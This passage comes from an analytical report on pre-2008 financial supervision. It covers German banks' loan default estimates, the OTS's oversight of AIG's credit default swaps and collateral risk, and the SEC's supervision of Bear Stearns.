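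He tests whether banks' estimates move when the value of a low estimate changes. In his theory, a bank knows which of several plausible models is right, but the regulator does not. If demand for loans rises, or the regulator tightens capital requirements, each euro of capital the bank saves becomes more valuable and more banks choose an optimistic model. Making requirements respond more sharply to reported risk has the same effect. A bank that makes honest mistakes has no reason to change its model in any of these cases.

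The German reform comes close to such an experiment. PDs began to affect capital for some loans before others, and PDs for newly made loans became less accurate only in the first group. Changes in loan demand would make a poorer test because demand tends to rise in good years, when few companies default. Accurate PDs would then fall just as banks gained more from understating them. A change in the rules need not coincide with a change in borrowers' health.

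A convincing test of this kind shows that banks in general responded to incentives, but not that a particular bank chose its model in bad faith, which a supervisor would need to establish before punishing it. Colliard therefore considers a penalty that a bank would pay, whatever its intent, if its losses would have been very unlikely under the model it reported. The 1996 backtest raised the multiplier for trading books in much the same way.

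With loans, the penalty may come too late. A bank that has only the €100 million of company loans from the earlier example, reports a PD of 0.5% and holds €5.57 million of capital would be insolvent after a loss of €7 million. The loss would be strong evidence that the PD was too low, but the bank would have nothing left to pay a penalty. A more cautious bank would survive the same loss and could pay. Colliard's remedies are costly. The government could promise to rescue only banks that had reported cautiously, set capital requirements high enough for every bank to survive long enough to pay, or reward banks for cautious estimates.

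### What the comparison could have told supervisors

Banks began reporting PDs to the register only in 2008, so the study shows how the rules worked once they were in force, over one recession and recovery in one country, not what caused the crisis. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) cite the crisis as evidence that large banks had weakened the financial system by using their modelling discretion. The backtesting record gives some support to that claim for trading books, but the German loan data do not support it.

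The Bundesbank collected the register's data as part of its own supervisory work. From 2008, the register held the default probabilities that different banks had assigned to the same company, so the Bundesbank could have found the gap without waiting for defaults. But supervisors judged models one at a time. A single model covers fewer loans, so chance explains more of its errors, and supervisors had hundreds of models to examine. Behn and colleagues stress that proving an already approved model systematically wrong is far from simple.

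They also consider whether supervisors noticed and kept quiet, either because the banks had influence over them or because lower requirements would encourage banks to adopt IRB. They cannot rule out the banks' influence, but they cite officials' later speeches as evidence against the second explanation. In 2014 the Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, said that the Basel Committee aimed to reduce banks' leeway in weighting risk, and he gave loans with few defaults as an example of loans whose PDs were hard to assess. The researchers found the largest errors among such loans.

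Supervisors could have compared different banks' estimates of the probability that the same company would default. But they also did not see the interest rates on individual loans, so they could not check a bank's estimate for a company against the rate it charged that company.

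## Questioning a firm without the data, staff or authority: the Office of Thrift Supervision and AIG

German supervisors could refuse to approve a bank's model, and the Bundesbank's register held figures that would have exposed a low estimate. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was in a weaker position with AIG. AIG needed nobody's approval for the model it used to judge its credit derivatives, and the law required the unit that sold these derivatives to hold very little capital against them. OTS examiners could inspect the firm, question its managers and press them to change. They had been doing so for about four years when, on 16 September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion to prevent its bankruptcy. The government's support eventually reached $182 billion.

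### One savings bank and a trillion-dollar group

AIG was the largest insurer in the United States, operating in about 130 countries with assets of roughly $1 trillion at the end of 2007. In 1999 the OTS gave it a charter for a savings bank, which opened the next year and had assets of about $1 billion. American law treats any company that owns a federal savings bank as a "savings and loan holding company", so the charter brought the whole group under OTS supervision. Scott Polakoff, the agency's acting director, explained this at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in March 2009, recorded in *American International Group* (2009).

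Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent, told the senators that AIG had in effect picked its own regulator by acquiring a savings bank. ProPublica's investigation *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?*, published two months after the rescue, quoted a former Senate lawyer who described a "stampede" of companies seeking savings bank charters. General Electric and General Motors also owned savings banks. Financial firms liked the OTS partly because it stressed minimizing red tape. Neither Dinallo nor the lawyer offered evidence of AIG's own motive.

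Congress designed this arrangement to stop parent companies from exploiting their savings banks, not for groups like AIG. *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), by the OTS's director for the north-east, sets out the history. Congress passed a stopgap law in 1959 and a full one in 1967. The head of the agency then in charge told senators in 1967 that the public had no reason to care how a company used an ordinary subsidiary, but that a savings bank was different because it held the public's savings and a public agency insured them. Congress amended the law in 1987, 1989 and 1999 without changing the law's purpose.

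The 1999 amendments also required the OTS to work through the supervisors of a group's insurance companies. It could ask an insurer directly for information only if the insurer's supervisor could not supply it, and only for certain purposes, such as assessing a material risk to the savings bank or its parent.

The OTS succeeded in protecting AIG's savings bank. AIG's derivatives unit never did business with the bank. In September 2008, as AIG ran out of cash, the OTS barred the bank from dealing with the rest of the group without the regulator's knowledge, and the bank stayed well capitalised. An examiner who asked only whether AIG's derivatives could hurt the bank would have had little cause for alarm.

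### Recognition from Europe

From 2003 the OTS began to look at large groups as a whole, partly because the European Union's Financial Conglomerates Directive required financial groups operating in Europe to have a supervisor for the entire group. European governments had worried about the lack of such supervision since 1991, when the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed and its supervisors in Luxembourg admitted that they had known nothing of its secret offshore dealings. An American group could meet the requirement if the Europeans judged its home supervisor to be equivalent to their own. The OTS sought this recognition on behalf of its firms, as the SEC did for the investment banks in its voluntary programme.

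In January 2007 the French banking commission recognised the OTS as an equivalent supervisor for AIG. C.K. Lee, who ran the OTS's team for international groups, told ProPublica that without this recognition AIG would have had to set up a new holding company in Europe. The recognition also let AIG avoid direct supervision of the group by a European body such as Britain's FSA, which had been warning publicly about credit derivatives. The OTS's director, John Reich, had told Congress in May 2006 that equivalence would let American firms avoid European tests of their key staff and demands for larger reserves.

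The OTS received "no additional authority or powers", as Finn put it. European officials could now treat AIG as a group with a competent overall supervisor, but the OTS still worked under a law about savings deposits. European regulators covered the derivatives unit only where its business ran through its French subsidiary, Banque AIG, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010). Congress had created the panel to scrutinise the financial rescues.

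The most likely harm from recognition was that it gave the FSA and others less reason to examine AIG for themselves during its last twenty months as an independent company. Recognition did not cause the dangerous contracts, which AIG had stopped selling a year earlier. The OTS and the FSA still sent examiners to each other's countries, and Polakoff rejected the idea that the London office had been out of his agency's reach.

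### What AIG sold

AIG's derivatives unit, AIG Financial Products, was nominally based in Connecticut but did much of its business in London and Paris. In 1998 it began selling credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller, for a regular fee, covers the buyer's loss if a named debt defaults. From 2004 it sold them on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) backed largely by American home mortgages, the kind of security on which UBS lost billions. AIG covered only the "super senior" slice, which would lose money only after every other slice, including those rated AAA, the top credit rating, had been wiped out.

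The parent company guaranteed all of the unit's contracts and was rated AAA until early 2005, so buyers generally let the unit sell protection without handing over cash at the start. The unit kept selling these swaps for almost a year after the parent lost that rating. It stopped in December 2005 because its managers saw that lenders were relaxing their standards for the mortgages behind the securities.

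By then the unit had about $80 billion of these swaps. Polakoff told the Senate Banking Committee that the total was $50 billion in his spoken statement, but gave both $65 billion and $80 billion in his written one. He may have been counting different groups of contracts. The highest figure fits best with *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* (2014), in which Hester Peirce, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, reports that AIG still had $78.2 billion of the swaps at the end of 2007.

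Those swaps made up only 15% of the unit's super senior business, which totalled $527.3 billion. Most of the rest covered corporate loans and bonds, or helped foreign banks reduce the capital their own regulators required.

### A model of the wrong danger

AIG's staff estimated the risk of the swaps with a model much like the credit rating agencies' models. They simulated long recessions, with falling ratings, defaults and partial recoveries, and calculated how often losses would reach the super senior slice. Until June 2007 the results suggested that the chance of a loss was remote even in the worst cases. But the staff had drawn those worst cases from past data, which contained nothing like the housing crash that followed.

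The model also left out a way AIG could lose cash without any default. Many buyers could demand collateral, meaning cash or securities handed over as a guarantee, if the CDO's market value fell or if a rating agency downgraded the CDO or AIG.

Suppose a CDO holds mortgage bonds worth $1 billion, and AIG covers the top slice of $700 million. Investors in the lower slices absorb the first $300 million of losses. If AIG uses its model to estimate that losses would reach $150 million in a deep recession, it expects to pay nothing. Then house prices fall, investors become nervous, and the top slice trades at 80 cents on the dollar. Under the simplest contract terms, the buyer of AIG's protection can now demand 20% of $700 million, or $140 million, in collateral, although the CDO has not missed a payment on that slice.

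| Fall in the market value of the super senior slices | Possible collateral on $78.2 billion of swaps |
|---|---|
| 10% | $7.8 billion |
| 20% | $15.6 billion |
| 30% | $23.5 billion |

These figures are rough because the contracts varied, but their scale is right. ProPublica reported from company filings that AIG's collateral requirements rose from $850 million in June 2007 to $16.5 billion a year later.

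A better estimate of credit losses would not have revealed the need for cash. In early 2008 AIG forecast losses of $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion on the swaps. An outside analysis AIG had obtained put them at $9 billion to $11 billion, but even the upper figure was well below the collateral AIG had to provide by that summer. Polakoff pointed out that by 30 September 2008 there had been no credit losses on the super senior slices. But lenders take time to foreclose on mortgages and count their losses, and the swaps' buyers could demand cash long before that.

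AIG's unit had not offset its risk with contracts in the other direction. It planned to collect fees until the CDOs matured. Joseph Cassano, the unit's chief executive, said it kept a reserve of easily sold securities to meet collateral calls, but the reserve was too small and the unit had to get cash from the parent. According to Peirce, executives at the parent did not know that collateral depended on the value of the CDOs, so they had not prepared for the demand.

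### What the examiners did

The OTS began targeted reviews of AIG's businesses, including the derivatives unit, in 2004. In 2006 it adopted a programme of continuous supervision for large groups, with a team of examiners at AIG's headquarters in New York. It also brought the group's American and foreign supervisors together once a year to question AIG's managers and share information.

| Date | AIG | OTS |
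|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Sells most of its swaps on mortgage-backed CDOs | Starts reviews of the derivatives unit |
| March 2006 | Has stopped selling these swaps, but keeps about $80 billion | Reports weaknesses in the unit's stress testing and credit risk management to AIG's board |
| Early 2007 | Tells investors it has fixed a serious weakness in its derivatives accounting | Recommends that AIG revisit its model's assumptions |
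| June 2007 | Must provide $850 million of collateral | Takes formal action against AIG's savings bank over mortgage lending |
| October–November 2007 | Records a $352 million fall in the value of the swaps | Tells the board to improve its oversight of risk, and lowers part of AIG's rating |
| March 2008 | Has just disclosed new errors in valuing the swaps | Downgrades AIG and asks for a plan within 30 days |
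| June 2008 | Must provide $16.5 billion of collateral | Is still waiting for the final plan |
| 28 August 2008 | Has submitted its plan a month earlier | Accepts the plan |
| 12 September 2008 | Has $8 billion of cash and may owe $18.6 billion within a week | Is in contact with other supervisors about AIG's shortage of cash |

By March 2006 the examiners had rightly told AIG's board that the unit's stress tests were weak, that it documented complex transactions poorly and that it did not clearly communicate how much risk it could take. But most of these findings were about procedures, and an AIG manager could have answered them by rewriting a policy without getting rid of any swaps. At the next examination the OTS saw only "nominal progress" and added more criticisms.

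In early 2007 the OTS recommended that AIG reconsider its model's assumptions because the market for subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, was deteriorating. The advice was good, but it was about credit losses. Peirce describes that year's examination of the swaps as a "cursory look", with a closer analysis of the unit's subprime exposure planned for 2008. In October the OTS told AIG's board to inform itself fully about the group's catastrophic risks. It listed credit, market, insurance and operational risk, but did not list liquidity risk, the danger of running short of cash.

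The OTS's letter of 10 March 2008 was its strongest step against the group. AIG missed the 30-day deadline and submitted its final plan on 28 July. The OTS approved the plan on 28 August, 171 days after the letter. In May, AIG raised about $20 billion from investors, which its managers thought would cover the collateral they expected the company to owe.

On Friday 12 September AIG told Federal Reserve officials that it might owe $18.6 billion in the following week if the rating agencies downgraded it, as it expected them to. By Saturday evening AIG's estimate of its total shortfall had doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion. The agencies downgraded it on Monday, and the Federal Reserve stepped in on Tuesday, 19 days after the OTS accepted the plan.

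### What the examiners could see

Missing data explains less of this than you might expect. Lee said his team had sampled the swap contracts and knew they had collateral provisions. The examiners therefore knew, at least in outline, about a danger that AIG's senior executives had reportedly missed.

The derivatives unit also had a public record of trouble. In 2004 the Justice Department accused one of its subsidiaries of helping another company commit securities fraud, and the unit paid an $80 million fine to settle. In 2005 AIG reported accounting errors and weaknesses related to derivatives totalling about $2.5 billion. Lee said that the OTS knew about the unit's accounting and risk management problems and raised them with AIG's executives.

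The examiners knew less about what the swaps were worth. They dealt mainly with AIG's central departments, such as risk management, internal audit and the treasury. But the derivatives unit restricted those departments' access to its valuations and models, so the OTS was relying on people who could not see the figures either.

Joseph St. Denis, a former SEC accountant, had joined the unit in June 2006 to repair its accounting. His appointment helped persuade AIG's managers that the unit had effective controls. In a written statement to Congress, reported by ProPublica, St. Denis said Cassano had told him he was being "deliberately excluded" from valuing the swaps because he "would pollute the process". He resigned in September 2007 and soon spoke to AIG's chief auditor and its outside accountants.

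Lee never dealt with St. Denis himself but thought his examiners might have known of the situation. In early 2008 AIG's outside auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), concluded that the unit's valuation process had a material weakness and that AIG's risk managers had too little access to its models. The OTS worked out from its own review and its discussions with PwC how far the unit had shut out the risk managers.

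A supervisor that cannot value a CDO can still notice that the firm's accountants cannot check the valuation. In 2006, the OTS could have asked AIG's risk managers for their own estimate of what the swaps were worth, and their inability to produce one would itself have been a finding.

In mid-2007 Goldman Sachs, which had bought some of the swaps, demanded more collateral from AIG. A lower valuation meant more cash for Goldman, but the disagreement still gave the OTS a second estimate of the same contracts, just as different banks' PDs for one borrower could have done for supervisors in Germany. The OTS questioned AIG about its valuations that summer and met its risk managers and auditors more often in the last quarter of the year.

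### The question that nobody asked

Most of the OTS's roughly 1,000 employees worked on savings banks, which rarely used derivatives. In a March 2007 report on financial regulation, GAO noted that the agency was small for the variety of firms it oversaw. According to ProPublica, GAO found that the OTS had one insurance specialist for several insurance groups.

That finding shows how thinly staffed the agency was, but a second insurance specialist would probably not have caught the problem. The OTS needed somebody who understood derivatives contracts and how a firm can run out of cash. It did not mention derivatives in the 48-page annual report it published in December 2007, when AIG was already posting collateral.

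The staff it did have kept changing. Lee left for another post in April 2008, a month after sending the letter to AIG, and the OTS disbanded his unit. Responsibility for AIG moved from Washington to Finn's regional office in July, two months before the rescue.

Lee said his team looked at the securities behind the swaps, saw top ratings and agreed with AIG that there was little credit risk. The examiners took the low fees buyers paid as another sign of safety, and AIG's $75 billion of highly rated assets also reassured them. Lee said "we missed the impact" of the collateral provisions.

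Each of these reassurances had a flaw. The rating agencies used models similar to AIG's, so a high rating was not fully independent of AIG's own estimate. A low fee showed only that buyers and sellers thought a loss unlikely. Much of AIG's wealth belonged to its insurance companies, and state law restricted the parent's use of money set aside for policyholders.

Polakoff defended the OTS by pointing out that PwC and the rating agencies had also accepted the model's assumptions. This shows that the OTS's examiners were no worse than others at judging credit losses. But the agreement was weak evidence that the model was right, because all of them relied on similar methods and the same history. PwC and the rating agencies were also not responsible for the safety of the whole group.

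The OTS could have tested the danger without a model of mortgage defaults. It could have asked AIG to list its contracts and work out what it would owe if the CDOs fell in value by 10%, 20% or 30% and its own credit rating fell by several notches. It could also have asked AIG to show which assets the parent could sell within a week to pay that amount. The March 2006 criticism of the unit's stress testing would have been a good occasion to ask.

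Polakoff objected that it was easy to say such things in hindsight. In 2004 AIG had an AAA rating and the economy was strong, and few people would have thought a 20% fall in the safest slice of a CDO plausible. That may explain why the OTS did not forecast the crash, but a stress test examines what would happen in an unlikely case, so it does not require a forecast.

### What the OTS could have ordered

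OTS officials disagreed about whether the agency's powers had been adequate. At the 2009 hearing Senator Jack Reed asked Polakoff whether the regulatory structure or a lack of resources had prevented the OTS from recognising the scale of the problem. "It was neither," Polakoff replied. When Donald Kohn, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, said that nobody had really supervised the derivatives unit, Polakoff interrupted to say that the OTS had been responsible for it. Polakoff told the Senate Banking Committee that the agency should have identified the liquidity risk in 2004, directed AIG to stop selling the swaps before December 2005, and made it try to sell some of the swaps it already had.

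Fourteen months later Finn put more weight on the limits of the law. He said it existed to protect savings banks, and the OTS had never had authority to protect the wider economy. He recommended that a future supervisor of insurance groups be able to set capital requirements, restrict activities and take full enforcement action against companies that had no other supervisor, which implies that he thought the OTS's powers fell short. He also noted that other supervisors covered about 85% of AIG, measured by capital. But the derivatives unit was in the remaining 15%, where the OTS had no other supervisor to rely on and the legal limits on questioning insurance companies did not apply.

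Both men were defending an agency that the Treasury secretary had proposed in 2008 to abolish. Polakoff's admission is more persuasive because it went against his agency's interest. But he was inconsistent, since elsewhere in the same written statement he said only that the OTS could have "requested" that AIG reduce its exposure.

The Congressional Oversight Panel reports, from a conversation with the OTS, that AIG's credit default swaps lay outside the agency's regulatory authority, but it also says that the OTS had "the power and the duty" to make AIG curb its risk. These statements are compatible if the first is about the contracts and the second is about the company. Congress had exempted credit default swaps from most regulation in 2000, so no agency set rules on how much capital or collateral a seller needed. The OTS could not write such rules, but it could still tell a particular firm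 that it was taking too much risk.

The OTS's power to force AIG to act is less certain. A formal order to give up profitable contracts might have faced a legal challenge, because the law centred on the safety of a savings bank that the swaps did not involve. The OTS never tested this. Lee called his March 2008 letter an "informal enforcement action", the mildest of the agency's options, which also included supervisory agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines.

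The OTS did take formal action against the savings bank. In June 2007 it imposed a supervisory agreement on the bank for failing to control an affiliate that arranged mortgages for it. AIG had to set aside $128 million to help borrowers at risk of losing their homes and to refund excessive fees. In the same month, AIG's collateral requirement was $850 million. The examiners took formal action in the field they knew, where the law was clearest, but used only advice and ratings where the sums were much larger.

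Tougher action in March 2008 would probably have come too late. Polakoff said that by the time the OTS recognised the danger, there was no orderly way to get rid of the swaps. An order could have made AIG raise cash sooner, but a public one might have frightened its lenders. The best time to act was before December 2005, while AIG was still selling the swaps, or in the following year, before the housing market began to unravel. In those years its examiners' belief that the swaps were safe held the OTS back more than a lack of power did.

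### Losses elsewhere, and the case against another supervisor

The OTS also argued that AIG had run short of cash, not capital, and that the swaps and securities lending had both caused the shortage. AIG's life insurers lent bonds and shares to other firms, took cash as security and invested it to earn a little extra. Most insurers that did this bought safe, short-term assets, but AIG put about 60% of the cash into mortgage-backed securities that would take years to mature, even though borrowers could return what they had borrowed and ask for their cash back every two weeks on average.

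The American part of the programme had shrunk from about $76 billion at its peak to $58 billion by 12 September 2008. Borrowers then asked for another $24 billion back by the end of the month. Dinallo, whose department supervised some of these insurers, blamed the derivatives unit for the run, and said that New York had found no comparable trouble at 25 other insurers with lending programmes. The timing supports his account of what started the run. But securities the programme had bought for roughly $40 billion were worth about $23.5 billion at the end of September, and that loss did not depend on the run.

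This weakens the claim that AIG had only a cash problem, as does its net loss of about $99 billion in 2008. Kohn told the senators that in mid-September the Federal Reserve had thought AIG needed only short-term cash, but that the problems turned out to be deeper.

Senator Reed pointed out that AIG's securities lending programme had moved heavily into mortgage securities at about the time its derivatives unit was pulling out. A supervisor who saw only one of these decisions might have found it reasonable, but one who saw the whole group might have noticed that AIG had no common view of mortgage risk. Polakoff agreed that the two businesses should have been consistent, and thought the agencies should go back and ask what their staffs had told each other. The OTS was the only body responsible for the whole group, but it relied on state supervisors for the insurers. Peirce concludes that the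 OTS does not appear to have focused on securities lending as a source of liquidity risk.

Peirce argues that AIG needed better risk management rather than another regulator. More than 400 regulators around the world oversaw some part of AIG, and its state-supervised insurers still got into serious difficulty. She thinks the government should have let AIG fail so that its resources could pass to private owners who would manage them better. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which criticised the rescue for different reasons, also doubted that the OTS or a better system of regulation could have prevented risks that AIG's own managers did not understand.

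Her account of the insurers usefully corrects the idea that one unregulated unit brought down a sound company. The case for relying on markets is weaker. Buyers of the swaps had good reason to check whether AIG could pay, but for years they accepted its credit rating instead. Some had the right to demand collateral, and Goldman used it in 2007, well before the OTS sent its letter. But those demands came about 18 months after AIG had stopped selling the swaps, when it could no longer get out of them cheaply. They also helped to turn a loss of confidence into a collapse.

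Four hundred regulators missed the danger, which is a good argument against adding one more with a partial view of the firm. Their failure is weaker evidence about what a single supervisor could have done with specialist staff, access to the contracts and a clear right to make AIG show how it would find the cash.

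## Making a firm act on a known weakness: the SEC and Bear Stearns

SEC staff knew far more about Bear Stearns than the OTS had known about AIG. They included specialists in market and credit risk, met the firm's risk managers regularly, and wrote memos about many of the weaknesses that later hurt the firm. Yet Bear Stearns kept adding mortgage securities until it could no longer easily sell them, and in March 2008 its lenders withdrew their funding within a week.

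Senator Charles Grassley then asked the SEC Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, to examine the staff's oversight. The auditors hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, to study the staff's memos and the firm's filings. The SEC blacked out many of the figures before it published the findings in September 2008.

### What the firms gained and what they accepted

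Investment banks had two reasons to join the SEC's programme. Capital requirements based on their own models were generally lower than those under the standard rule, and SEC supervision of the whole group satisfied the European Union, as OTS supervision did for AIG.

In return, each firm agreed to:

- keep the group's capital at 10% or more of risk-weighted assets, the Federal Reserve's standard for a "well-capitalised" bank holding company, and warn the SEC if it was likely to fall below that;
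- hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing;
- maintain a documented system for controlling risk;
- report regularly on the whole group and open the books of the parent and its unregulated subsidiaries.

About 13 people monitored the firms in teams of three, mainly by holding meetings and reading filings. Another seven inspected the firms from an office that had no head. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved inspections of the parent companies from a separate office to the division that ran the programme, but eighteen months later the division had not completed any.

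A firm could leave the programme at any time. Staff told the auditors that this caused tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose tougher requirements. But a firm that left would have lost its lower capital requirements and might have had to reorganise its European business, so the SEC had some bargaining power too.

### Approval before the inspection was finished

The SEC admitted Bear Stearns to the programme in November 2005. Of the five firms it supervised directly, it approved four before finishing their inspections. It approved Bear Stearns before its inspectors had sent the firm a formal letter listing the problems they found. The staff replied that the commissioners knew the state of each inspection and that the firms had already answered the findings orally.

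One finding was that Bear Stearns did not keep its internal auditors' working papers. SEC staff said that the firm agreed to keep them and that staff later relied on access to them, but the SEC Office of Inspector General found that nobody had verified the correction. The finding mattered more because the staff let internal auditors report on each firm's risk controls, although the programme's rules required outside auditors to do so. The staff argued that the outside auditors, afraid of being sued, would agree only to a box-ticking review.

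The inspectors also raised a problem with the firm's VaR models. After the 2007 reorganisation, they thought the division that ran the programme was responsible for following it up, but that division assumed the inspectors still were and did not think the problem was material. The staff had no formal system for tracking whether firms fixed such problems. The SEC inspected risk management across the whole of Bear Stearns only when the firm applied to join the programme.

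### Mortgage models that nobody had fully reviewed

Bear Stearns's main business was buying and selling mortgage securities, but in 2006 its risk managers were experts in other kinds of derivatives. The team was understaffed, and several members left at critical times. Kyle concluded that Bear Stearns should have reviewed its mortgage models before the subprime market broke in February 2007, but still hadn't finished when it collapsed. SEC staff disputed this, saying that the firm had presented three completed model reviews in September 2006 and reviewed its main mortgage models between then and the end of 2007. Even on the staff's dates, some of that work came after the losses had begun.

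Its VaR model also left out a risk to its largest business, which was that spreads could widen on mortgages of good or fairly good quality that no government-backed agency had guaranteed. A spread is the extra interest that investors demand over a safe government bond. When spreads widen, the price of a security falls even if no borrower has missed a payment. If a firm holds $10 billion of securities whose price falls 4% for each percentage point that the spread widens, it loses $800 million when spreads widen by two points. A VaR model that leaves out spreads captures none of this risk. Backtesting could not reveal the gap while spreads stayed steady.

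The SEC received VaR figures from the risk managers' models, but the traders used different models. A trader usually offsets part of a position's risk with another position, and uses a model to decide how large the second one should be. Suppose a trader holds $100 million of mortgage securities and his model shows a $4 million loss if interest rates rise by one point. He sells enough borrowed government bonds to gain $4 million in that case, and considers himself hedged. If the risk managers' model puts the loss on the securities at $6 million, that model shows him still losing $2 million.

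| Interest rates rise by one point | Trader's model | Risk managers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on mortgage securities | $4 million | $6 million |
| Gain on government bonds | $4 million | $4 million |
| Remaining loss | None | $2 million |

When a trader's model and the risk managers' model disagree, at least one must be wrong. If the trader's is wrong, he is taking a risk he does not know about. If the risk managers' is wrong, the supervisor is getting a figure that misstates the firm's risk. Kyle found that Bear Stearns used VaR more for reports to regulators than for managing its own risk. For loan models, supervisors tried to prevent banks from keeping a model mainly for regulators by requiring a bank to use the model in its own business before using it to set capital.

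The staff defended one of the practices that Kyle described. Traders valued their positions mainly from recent market prices instead of models, which is the preferred method under accounting standards. Kyle was concerned that prices become unreliable when trading dries up, and a firm must then rely on models it has neglected.

### Warnings without consequences

The staff's memos let the auditors compare what the SEC knew with what it asked for.

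| What SEC staff knew | When | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage holdings had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits | Before November 2005 | Made no effort to limit them |
| The firm had proposed stress tests for wider mortgage spreads | 2005 | No record that the firm ran the tests or discussed them with staff until 2007 |
| The firm seemed to be adjusting its balance sheet at the end of each quarter | Early 2006 | Did not require it to reduce its leverage |
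| A subsidiary was having trouble of the kind that later hit the American subprime market | April to June 2006 | Did not press the firm to test for a subprime collapse or hold fewer such loans |
| Write-downs on the riskiest mortgage slices were worse than the firm could have predicted | Early 2007 | Discussed the losses, but did not press hard enough for tougher scenarios |

Kyle found that the staff's memos never discussed the worst threat to Bear Stearns, a fall in house prices that would damage the mortgages while nobody would buy the securities. The staff answered that the whole banking industry had failed to foresee the scale of the housing decline and that Bear Stearns's stress tests matched common practice. This is a fair defence against the charge that the staff should have predicted the crisis, but it does not explain why they did little after the write-downs of early 2007, a year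 before the firm failed.

By July 2007 the losses had spread to securities with AAA ratings, and Bear Stearns lost $570 million in a month. Towards the end of the year, it added house prices to its models and developed a scenario for a housing-led recession. By then its mortgage securities were hard to sell, so the firm could use the better models to choose hedges but could do little to reduce its holdings.

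Two hedge funds that Bear Stearns managed collapsed in June 2007. The firm had lent heavily to one of them, the High Grade fund, against mortgage securities. If a fund has no other assets and owes 100 against securities worth 105, the lender loses 10 if the securities fall to 90 but still gets back only 100 if they rise to 120. Kyle argued that Bear Stearns should have held at least as much capital against the loan as if it owned the securities, and found no evidence that the SEC's staff had pressed for significantly more capital. The staff replied that the collateral exceeded the loan and that the firm's capital charges were higher than Basel II required. When the fund could not repay, Bear Stearns took the securities onto its own books and later wrote down much of what remained.

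Investors did not learn much from the SEC either. Another division, which reviews companies' annual reports, took seven and a half months to ask Bear Stearns for more detail about its subprime holdings. It then granted several extensions, and the firm replied on 31 January 2008. The division finished reviewing the reply on 2 April, more than two weeks after the firm agreed to be sold.

### A ratio above 10% to the end

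According to its own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate, Bear Stearns met the SEC's capital standard throughout its time in the programme, including the week it collapsed. Yet its assets were about 33 times its equity, so a fall of about 3% in their value would have wiped out the equity.

Both figures can be right. A firm with assets of 100 and capital of 3 has a capital ratio of 10% if its risk-weighted assets are 30, an average risk weight of 30%. A VaR model that leaves out the risk of wider spreads lowers risk-weighted assets and so raises the ratio. The SEC staff said they partly corrected for such omissions by adding fixed percentage charges, which came to several times the VaR charge.

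Bear Stearns also exceeded the SEC's liquidity standard. It had to keep $5 billion in cash and easily sold assets, half the requirement for each of the other four firms, and in early March 2008 it had $21 billion. But the SEC's test assumed that a firm could still borrow against good collateral in a crisis. Bear Stearns doubted this. It had been arranging secured loans in advance since November 2006, and it had its own test covering 60 days of cash flows. In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders refused it secured loans even when the collateral was worth more than the loan. On Sunday 16 March it agreed to be sold to JP Morgan, which eventually paid $10 a share. The shares had traded as high as $77 the week before the run.

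The staff concluded that Bear Stearns failed for lack of cash, not capital. They compared the supervisors' standards to a levee. International rules required one eight feet high, the SEC built it to ten, and the flood reached fifteen. The auditors thought that thin capital might have been one reason lenders left. The firm had recently sold a ten-year bond at 3.62 percentage points above the Treasury rate, and by March it was trading at 4.60 points above. The staff objected that borrowing costs had risen for every financial company. The episode cannot settle the argument. More capital gives lenders less reason to leave, but a run can bring down even a solvent firm. The bond price gave the staff a current estimate of the firm's health that did not depend on its models. The auditors recommended using such prices to decide when a firm must raise capital.

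### What the staff could have demanded

The SEC Office of Inspector General found no sign that the staff had formally required or informally pressed Bear Stearns to raise equity before March 2008, and the firm raised none in 2007 or 2008. The staff acted as though they had no mandate to seek more equity while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10%. But under Pillar 2 of Basel II, which the SEC's supervision programme followed, supervisors should expect firms to hold more than the minimum and should step in early if a firm's risks call for it.

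Given what they knew, the staff could have asked for:

- more capital than 10%, because of the firm's concentration in mortgages;
- a limit on new mortgage positions until independent risk managers had finished reviewing the models;
- full capital deductions for more kinds of assets that were hard to sell, as they already required for some of the riskiest mortgage slices;
- capital against the loan to the High Grade fund as if the firm owned the collateral;
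- a test of what would happen if house prices fell and the mortgage market froze, with a plan for raising cash;
- a meeting with the board about how much risk it was willing to take, which the staff never held at any of the firms.

The staff replied that Bear Stearns's focus on mortgages was a business strategy, obvious to the market as well as the SEC, and that it was not their job to dictate strategy. They saw their task as checking that the firm measured and controlled its risks. But they also said they had told firms in the programme to reduce oversized exposures to particular countries and instruments, so they could have done the same with mortgages.

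In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox attributed the auditors' main findings to the lack of specific legal authority over the parent companies of investment banks. He said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that firms' ability to withdraw at will had weakened the programme's mandate. He also announced that the programme was ending.

His own staff gave the same auditors a different account. They wrote that they had always believed they had broad authority to make a broker-dealer or its parent raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. The 2004 rule let the SEC attach further conditions to a firm's permission to use its own models. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the SEC had no law that directly governed the parent company but could set conditions on a permission the parent wanted to keep.

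The staff's account explains the Bear Stearns case better. The firm's freedom to leave would have mattered if the SEC had demanded more capital and Bear Stearns had threatened to go. But the staff made no such demand before March 2008, so the SEC never found out whether the firm would have complied. Cox's argument may still explain some of the staff's caution, since people are less likely to give an order they doubt they can enforce.

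The auditors had not tried to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and said they had no specific evidence that any of the failures they described had directly contributed. The SEC's managers agreed with 21 of the 26 recommendations, but the staff who ran the programme called the report fundamentally flawed. They complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with them, and that the auditors had not interviewed the division's senior managers or asked Bear Stearns's managers about critical points. The auditors had also relied heavily on informal notes that did not record all of the staff's work. These are good reasons to doubt the auditors' judgement of particular models, but they weaken the main finding less, because the staff's reply did not point to any instruction to Bear Stearns to cut its mortgage holdings or raise capital.

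### Whether the 2004 rule raised leverage

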